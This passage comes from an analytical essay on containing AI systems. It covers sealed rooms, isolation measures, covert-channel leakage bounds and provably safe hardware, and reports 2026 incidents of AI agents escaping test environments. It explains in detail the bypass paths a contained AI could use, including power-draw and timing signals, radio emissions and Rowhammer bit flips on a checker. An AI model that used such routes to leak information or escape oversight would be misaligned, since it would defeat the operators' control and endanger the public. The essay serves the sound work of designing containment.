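Cohen and colleagues also sketch a real room, which they consider elaborate but well within the budget of a nation or a large company. The operator sits in a glass box inside a concrete box, with a near-vacuum between the two. A second concrete box surrounds the first, with another near-vacuum between them, and includes a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. The computer is built into the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass.

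Sensors monitor the pressure in both vacuums. If it rises before the episode has ended properly, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues argue that the operator's job would still be much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

Their case that the room is sealed rests on three physical assumptions:

- Information can cross space only through matter waves (such as sound), packets of matter, light and gravitational waves.
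- The operator can't start a nuclear reaction with only a body and some clothes.
- The operator can't control any emission of particles that pass through glass.

This is a better way to list bypass paths than Lampson's because it starts from the ways anything can travel rather than from the tricks somebody has thought of. Going through the possibilities one by one, they consider gravitational waves from a moving person far too weak to detect. A detector could in theory track the operator's movements from the neutrinos (subatomic particles that pass through almost everything) that the operator's body blocks, but a typical person blocks only about one every few years.

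Vibration is the hardest path to close, because something solid has to hold the glass box up. Cohen and colleagues propose a support that cancels vibrations along part of its length and adds random noise along the rest. They argue that, because an operator can produce only a limited amount of energy in an episode, the support can keep the escaping information below any chosen number of bits. They leave the support's detailed design as an unsolved engineering problem.

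The argument covers signals from the operator's body. It doesn't give a similar bound for the heat or power supply of the computer, which is inside the outer vacuum and the Faraday cage. A battery inside the concrete would avoid running a power cable through the vacuum, but the vacuum would insulate the room, so heat would build up inside. A person gives off about 100 watts, so with a 200-watt computer the total would be 300 watts, which could be absorbed by melting about 3 kilograms of ice an hour. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts would melt about 1,100 tonnes an hour, so in practice it would need pipes or ducts through the walls to remove the heat, and the temperature of whatever flowed out would depend on the computation.

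### Is containment incomputable?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that containment is impossible in principle. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a version in 2021. The argument uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will finish on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

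"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" treats a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives data D about the state of the world and acts on the world as a function of its output, R(D). The paper calls the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy has to decide whether R(D) will do harm.

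Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could always decide this. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I.
2. If T finishes, it runs a routine that harms people.

This program does harm if and only if T finishes, so applying Harm to it would show whether T finishes. No procedure can do that for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is correct, but it is about deciding what a program will do, which isolation doesn't require. A machine with no connection to the world can't harm people through its output, whatever program it runs. Alfonseca and colleagues don't count this as containment, because it also stops harmless programs from acting. Their theorem therefore rules out a filter that is both perfectly safe and perfectly permissive for every possible program.

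The grid checker doesn't need to be such a filter. It never has to predict what the controller's program will do next, and it can replace any byte it can't show is safe. This sometimes blocks a harmless byte, which makes the plant less efficient but no less safe. If the controller's program runs forever without producing a byte, the checker sends the replacement when the hour is up.

The proof even relies on complete mediation, because the new program has to be harmless while T is running. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by saying that a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, is isolated from the external world. That is true of the model, but on a real computer, running T could overheat a cable or flip bits in another program's memory before T finished. The proof also requires Harm to simulate R(D) without affecting the world, so running that simulation safely would require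 an isolated computer.

Their objection to verification is stronger. They argue that formal verification works only for restricted classes of programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent machine would be useful precisely because it can run any program on data about the whole world. This is a serious problem for verifying the AI itself, but less of one for a checker on a narrow channel. A narrow channel also limits what the AI can do for us, though, since a byte is enough to run a power plant but not to convey a cure for a disease.

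The same construction applies to bypass paths if the routine that harms people is replaced with one that sends a radio signal by varying its memory traffic. It shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever send such a signal. An operator therefore can't rely on screening to reject exactly the programs that would use the path. The operator has to accept only a restricted class of programs or block the path for all of them, for example with a metal enclosure, which works without anyone examining the code.

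### What each kind of isolation closes

The usual measures, such as sandboxes and shielded rooms, are meant to contain a computation's effects. Babcock's slides also list homomorphic encryption, which makes the steps of a computation meaningless to anyone without a key, and the key stays on another machine.

A toy version shows how a computer can work on numbers that it can't read. All arithmetic wraps around, so 0 follows 255. The key holder wants to add 100 and 37, and disguises each by adding a secret number to it. With the secret numbers 200 and 77, 100 becomes 44 and 37 becomes 114. The computer adds these and returns 158. The key holder then subtracts 200 and 77 and gets 137. Real schemes can also multiply encrypted numbers, and addition and multiplication are enough to carry out any calculation of fixed length.

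Computing on encrypted data can do more for mediation than hide secrets. The computer can't read the data, so it can't choose a branch of a program based on whether a number is positive or negative. It has to calculate both branches and combine the results, so its sequence of operations and memory accesses is the same whatever the data are. If the AI's program is encrypted along with the data, the AI can't hammer a row of memory or send a radio signal by pausing, because it has no control over what the hardware does next. The hardware still uses power and gives off heat, but the AI can't choose the pattern, so the encryption applies Lampson's masking at the level of single instructions.

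Homomorphic encryption is slow because it vastly increases the computation required, and it is far from practical for a large AI model. It also doesn't change the decrypted output, so a checker still has to examine it.

| Measure | What it closes | What it leaves open | What it costs in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (the operating system restricts what one program may do) | Forbidden files, network connections and other programs' memory, if the rules and the kernel are correct | Kernel flaws, wrong settings, shared caches, bit flips, all physical emissions | Little; some tools won't run |
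| Virtual machine | Direct access to the host's operating system and devices | Flaws in the software that runs the virtual machine, shared hardware, all physical emissions | Some speed; sharing graphics processors becomes harder |
| Separate machine | Caches, processors and memory chips shared with the checker | The link between the machines, any shared power supply, radio, sound and heat | Extra hardware and a slower, narrower link |
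| Air gap | Wired and wireless networks, while the gap lasts | Emissions, people, removable drives, tampering with tests and firmware | No live data, online tools or remote work |
| Shielding with filtered power | Most radio signals and fast changes in power draw, within the range the engineers designed for | Slow changes in power draw, heat, vibration, anything that passes through the door | A special room, harder cooling and maintenance |
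| Computation on encrypted data | Signals and bit flips that the program causes by choosing its operations | The decrypted output, the key holder's machine, steady heat and power draw, faulty hardware | Too slow for large models |

No single measure in the table makes the assumption true. Neither an air gap nor a virtual machine blocks radio emissions, so combining them doesn't either. A separate machine in a shielded room, with a serial wire to the checker, leaves far fewer channels open. This setup would suit the 200-watt controller well but would be very hard to build for a model that runs on thousands of processors and needs megawatts of cooling.

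A container's usefulness also affects its security. Babcock and colleagues warn that if a container gets in researchers' way, someone may disable a critical part of it to get the work done. A strict container that people sometimes switch off may therefore protect less than a looser one that they leave on.

### What has gone wrong in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their AI agents had reached other organisations' systems from test environments. Public accounts suggest the causes were ordinary. Anthropic's cases occurred in evaluations that people had misconfigured, and according to The Next Web, OpenAI's agents needed no hardware flaw to escape. This fits Babcock and colleagues' view that software faults are more pressing than exotic physics.

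Reported incidents would probably involve network escapes even if physical paths were easy to use, because an agent that can get out through the network has no reason to try anything harder. It might try physical paths if the network path were closed. The reports are also a biased sample, since a break-in leaves logs and a victim who may complain, while a stolen secret sent by radio may leave no trace. The incidents are therefore good evidence that ordinary faults happen, but weak evidence that covert physical leaks don't.

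Even so, it is fairly clear that closing network routes should come before shielding the room, since shielding achieves little while the computer inside can still reach the internet. Configuration faults are also among the easiest to find. Before each run, an engineer can check from inside the box that every forbidden connection fails, and can set the system to refuse any connection that nobody has explicitly allowed. The kernel proofs assume a correct initial configuration, so these steps are still necessary. If an engineer mistakenly gives the grid controller permission to write to the plant's wire, even a verified kernel will let it do so.

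The specification then determines what to spend money on. An operator concerned only with the grid's frequency should isolate the checker and limit how fast the data centre's load can change. The operator needs radio shielding only if the controller must also keep the grid's weak points secret.

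## Can a guarantee tolerate a small, measured amount of leakage?

As a less demanding alternative to closing a covert channel, Lampson proposed limiting its capacity, the highest rate, in bits per second, at which it can reliably carry information. Such limits protect large secrets well but are much worse at preventing harm, because one bit can be enough to cause it.

### How slow is slow enough?

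The US Defense Department gave figures for tolerable leakage in its criteria for evaluating secure computers, nicknamed the Orange Book. According to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, the criteria first appeared in August 1983 and became a department standard in December 1985.

The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classifies a channel as fast if it carries more than 100 bits a second. Under the guideline, a computer that holds classified data at several levels of secrecy shouldn't contain a fast channel, but a channel slower than 1 bit a second is "acceptable in most application environments". Wherever possible, the system should also be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

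The figure of 100 came from computer terminals, many of which ran at about that speed. The tolerance for slow channels was also practical, because some were so deep in a system's design that removing them would have slowed the machine for everyone. Neither number depends on what the secret is. A limit of 1 bit a second protects a 100-gigabyte file of model weights very well, because leaking it would take about 25,000 years, but it hardly protects a 256-bit encryption key, which would leak in just over four minutes.

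Anyone who sets a limit on leakage also has to show that the channel's capacity is within it. Experiments like Guri's can't show this, because a test that sends 100 bits a second establishes only that the capacity is at least 100 bits a second. Someone with a better code or antenna might send more.

The 200-watt grid controller is simple enough for a calculation. Take the earlier case of an outsider who reads the building's meter once a second, through noise with a standard deviation of 2,000 watts. A formula from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, limits the capacity per reading to

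½ log₂(1 + S/N),

where S is the variance of the signal and N the variance of the noise. The signal stays within 100 watts of its midpoint, so S is at most 10,000, and N is 4,000,000. This gives 0.0018 bits a second, or about 6.5 bits an hour. The simple averaging scheme described earlier managed one bit an hour, so even the cleverest code could do only about six times better.

If a smoothing circuit cut the 200-watt swing to 20 watts, the capacity would fall to about a hundredth of its original value, because S depends on the square of the swing. But the calculation assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from one second to the next. It also assumes one reading a second, and a faster meter might pick up more.

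### Removing the shared hardware

Proctor and Neumann opposed tolerating slow channels in most systems, because a slow channel only delays a leak. They accepted them only in special cases, such as when military information would stop being secret before it could get out.

They preferred to remove the sharing that creates the channels. When a system divides a common resource according to demand, each program can tell how much the others are using. In the course slides *Confinement*, Hook (2007) calls resource sharing the root problem and quotes Steven Lipner's 1975 judgement that closing the covert channel seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

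Proctor and Neumann looked for ways to share hardware without this channel:

- Under static allocation, each level of secrecy gets a fixed share, even if it leaves the share idle.
- Under delayed allocation, more secret programs borrow what less secret ones aren't using. The system takes as long to hand over an idle resource as to reclaim a borrowed one, so the less secret programs can't detect the loan.
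- Under manual allocation, operators change the shares using information from outside the system, never the programs' own demands.

They doubted that a general-purpose processor could practically use these methods for everything it shares. They therefore recommended having each processor handle only one level of secrecy, and sharing only simple devices such as specially designed disk drives. Processors were getting cheaper, so using more of them might reduce efficiency little or not at all. At the time, nobody had tried to build such a drive.

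They also pointed out that covert channels threaten integrity in the same way, since an untrusted program can use one to contaminate trusted data. The grid's checker is exposed to this danger, which supports giving it its own processor.

Separate processors may still share electricity, but the same methods apply to it. Suppose a data centre needs 60 megawatts on average and 100 at most. With a static allocation, it would draw 100 megawatts all the time, running pointless work whenever its real work needed less. This would remove the swings in power use but waste 28,800 megawatt-hours in 30 days. With a manual allocation, an operator could set a lower level each day based on the weather forecast, and the data centre would waste only the electricity needed to reach that level.

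### A bound on information

Suppose the computation can affect the world only through the approved output O and a known leak Z, such as the power draw. Then

I(C; W) ≤ H(O) + H(Z).

As before, I(C; W) is the average number of bits that the state of the world afterwards, W, reveals about the computation, C. H(O) is the entropy of the output, the average amount of information it contains, and H(Z) is the entropy of the leak. For a one-byte output, H(O) is 8 bits if all 256 values are equally likely and less otherwise.

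The proof takes three steps:

1. I(C; W) ≤ I(C; O, Z). The world depends on the computation only through O and Z, so it can't reveal more about the computation than O and Z do together.
2. I(C; O, Z) ≤ H(O, Z). The output and the leak can't reveal more information than they contain.
3. H(O, Z) ≤ H(O) + H(Z). The two sides are equal if O and Z are independent. If the leak merely repeats the byte, it adds nothing.

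C must be something that outside events don't also influence, such as the program and the secrets in the machine at the start of the month. Otherwise C and W could be correlated even without a leak. Under complete mediation, Z never varies, so H(Z) is zero and only the output counts.

Over 30 days, the controller sends 720 bytes, or 5,760 bits. A leak of 1 bit a second carries 2,592,000 bits in the same time, 450 times as much.

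| Path | Most it can carry in 30 days | Compared with the approved output |
|---|---|---|
| Approved output, 8 bits an hour | 5,760 bits | 1 |
| Building's power meter, 6.5 bits an hour | about 4,700 bits | 0.8 |
| Leak of 1 bit in 10 seconds | 259,200 bits | 45 |
| Leak of 1 bit a second | 2,592,000 bits | 450 |
| Leak of 100 bits a second | 259,200,000 bits | 45,000 |

If the machine leaks 1 bit a second, the checker inspects only about 0.2 percent of the information that can leave it. The leak would have to be no faster than 8 bits an hour to carry no more than the output does, and even the slow heat channel between neighbouring computers can reach that rate.

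### Fewer bits don't mean less harm

The bound limits how many different messages can get out, regardless of what each one does. If an accomplice is ready to cut a power line and is waiting for a signal, one bit is enough to start the attack. If the controller also picks the most damaging hour in a 720-hour month, that choice carries only log₂ 720, or about 9.5 bits.

Entropy is also an average, so rare signals hardly affect it. A leak that sends a signal in only one of every thousand hours has an entropy of about 0.011 bits an hour, even if each signal causes a blackout.

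Some harm doesn't even need a reader, as when Rowhammer flips the checker's approval bit.

A limit on bits does help against harm that requires a lot of information. Suppose the leak can take at most 2ᵇ different values, and imagine replacing it with a random guess among them. The guess matches what the machine would have sent with probability 1/2ᵇ, and in that case everything happens as it would have with the real leak. Therefore

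P(harm with the leak) ≤ 2ᵇ × P(harm with a random guess).

An attacker with one try at a 128-bit key has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing it without help. If 28 bits leak, the chance is still at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. But a random signal would pick the worst hour for cutting the line with probability 1/720. If 10 bits leak, the bound on that probability is 2¹⁰/720, or about 1.4, which rules out nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

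### One bit per use

A contributor to an online forum proposed rationing an AI system's output. Each use would communicate at most one bit, and people would use the system no more than N times. The premise is that the system can't dangerously manipulate anyone with fewer than N bits.

The contributor also raised several problems with this. The system might answer some questions faster than others, or use more energy on them. If each delay carries another 11.8 bits, as the timing of the grid controller's byte could, a hundred uses convey about 1,280 bits instead of 100. Releasing every answer on the hour would again prevent the timing leak, but the operator would have to hide variations in energy use separately. Researchers who study the model's internal workings could also receive messages through them.

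A refusal to answer also carries information, so a system that can answer yes, answer no or stay silent can convey up to log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits per use.

Nobody knows a good value for N, and it probably depends on the period, since a thousand hostile bits in a minute may be more dangerous than a thousand in a year. The contributor suggested using the first few bits to find higher safe values. That seems risky because it relies on advice from the system that the limit is supposed to restrict.

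Even a sound value of N would protect only against manipulation. If someone asks whether a bridge is safe and the system wrongly says yes, that one-bit answer can lead to deaths without manipulating anyone.

### Putting the leak into the world model

A guarantee about harm therefore has to limit what a leak can do, as well as how much information it carries. One way is to overapproximate the leak in the world model, as with the data centre's load, but this requires establishing the range of values the leak could take.

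Physics sometimes makes leakage easy to bound. If a breaker limits the grid controller to 300 watts and the controller has no large battery, by conservation of energy it can't keep putting more than 300 watts into the room, whatever program it runs. This is a good bound on the controller's direct effect on the grid's frequency, but a poor one on what it can reveal, since a receiver can pick up radio signals far weaker than a watt.

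*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes much more than a breaker. Its provably compliant hardware would also block any program that lacks a proof of compliance. This would help with mediation because engineers would have to rule out bypass effects only for the permitted programs.

They suggest treating a physical system as approximately a computation. A key challenge, they say, is to bound the error in this approximation and turn that bound into practical limits on behaviour. This is the central problem for mediation, because describing a chip as ones and zeros leaves out physical effects such as heat and radio emissions. They list the problem as a research topic and don't claim to have solved it.

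They also suggest fitting devices with sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure. A precise contract would specify when a device must warn the network or erase its secrets. The sensors are meant to detect tampering, but similar ones could also detect a computer's own emissions. They would like a proof that the sensors catch every physically possible attack. They acknowledge that an attacker could trigger automatic erasure to disable the device.

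A chip may also differ from its design. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that adds a hidden capacitor to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor until it opens a backdoor. They propose protecting the manufacturing process, recording where each chip has been, and designing chips so that flaws are easy to detect by inspection.

With this attack, a chip can violate a safety property even though its design has a valid proof, because the proof is about a chip without the capacitor. This also shows a limit to one of their main arguments, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.

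One proposal is for an operating system to save time by remembering which programs' proofs it has already checked. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against relying on remembered checks. Remembering a proof check is safe only if the program can't change afterwards, and a bit flip could change it.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification but thinks many papers substantially overstate what it can do. Critics of provably safe AI stress that a proof is about a mathematical description, and someone still has to show that the physical machine matches it. For example, engineers formally checked the design of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the check didn't cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. Critics therefore expect any guarantee about a physical machine to need continual inspection.

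Another objection, which Goertzel makes in a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), is that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

Defenders can reply that known physics describes ordinary matter extremely well at the energies found in a computer. This seems right, since nobody needs new physics to explain why a memory cell loses charge. It is harder to work out what the known laws imply for billions of transistors whose exact shapes and defects nobody has measured.

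Defenders also point out that engineers don't have to verify every possible machine, because they can design machines that are easy to verify. That is a good answer for a small checker on its own circuit board, but much less convincing for a data centre, where the hardware is far more complicated and operators often replace parts.

### Stating mediation as a separate assumption

Engineers can also state complete mediation as a separate assumption, without proving it, and give evidence for it. Moon and Varshney do part of this by naming effect exclusivity as an assumption. The operator of a real system can add the evidence, a probability that the assumption holds, and a rule for when to stop relying on the guarantee.

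The grid controller's original guarantee might read: "In any hour, the chance that the controller pushes the frequency outside 49.5 to 50.5 hertz is at most one in a million." The operator could replace it with this:

1. We have proved that, if every setting reaches the plant through a working checker and the world model is accurate, the chance that the settings push the frequency outside 49.51 to 50.49 hertz is at most 10⁻⁶ an hour.
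2. We assume that the controller's computer doesn't change the frequency by more than 0.01 hertz in any other way, and doesn't alter the checker or what it sends to the plant. We estimate that the chance of a violation is at most 10⁻⁴ an hour.
3. Our evidence is that the checker has its own circuit board and power supply, a breaker limits the controller to 300 watts, and we found no violation in 30,000 hours of tests.
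4. Separate instruments record the controller's power draw, the checker's memory errors and every setting that arrives at the plant. If a reading leaves its permitted range, or the plant receives a setting that the checker didn't send, this guarantee ends and the plant switches to a backup schedule that we have verified separately.
5. This guarantee doesn't cover secrecy. We estimate that the building's power meter can reveal up to 6.5 bits an hour to someone who reads it once a second.

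(The test hours and the monitoring are invented for the example.) The proof uses a slightly narrower frequency band, which leaves room for small effects through other paths. The guarantee therefore also includes known leaks in the model and relies on the separate assumption for the rest.

Adding the two probabilities gives a bound of 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about a hundred times the original figure. Over 30 days, the chance of harm is at most about 7.3 percent. The proof accounts for less than 0.1 percentage points of this, and the assumption for the rest.

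The 30,000 test hours support the estimate of 10⁻⁴ at 95 percent confidence if they are independent and resemble normal operation. They would take about three and a half years on one machine, or four months on ten.

Monitoring can lower the bound if it catches violations before they do harm. Suppose engineers deliberately cause 30 faults and the instruments catch all of them in time. At 95 percent confidence, the instruments miss fewer than one in ten faults of that kind. If real violations are similar, the assumption's share of the risk falls to 10⁻⁵ an hour, and the 30-day bound falls to about 0.8 percent. However, engineers can only cause faults they have thought of, so the improvement may not apply to paths they don't know about.

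If the operator installs a new program, the breaker and the separate board still provide the same protection, but the operator has to repeat the tests or rely on a weaker bound.
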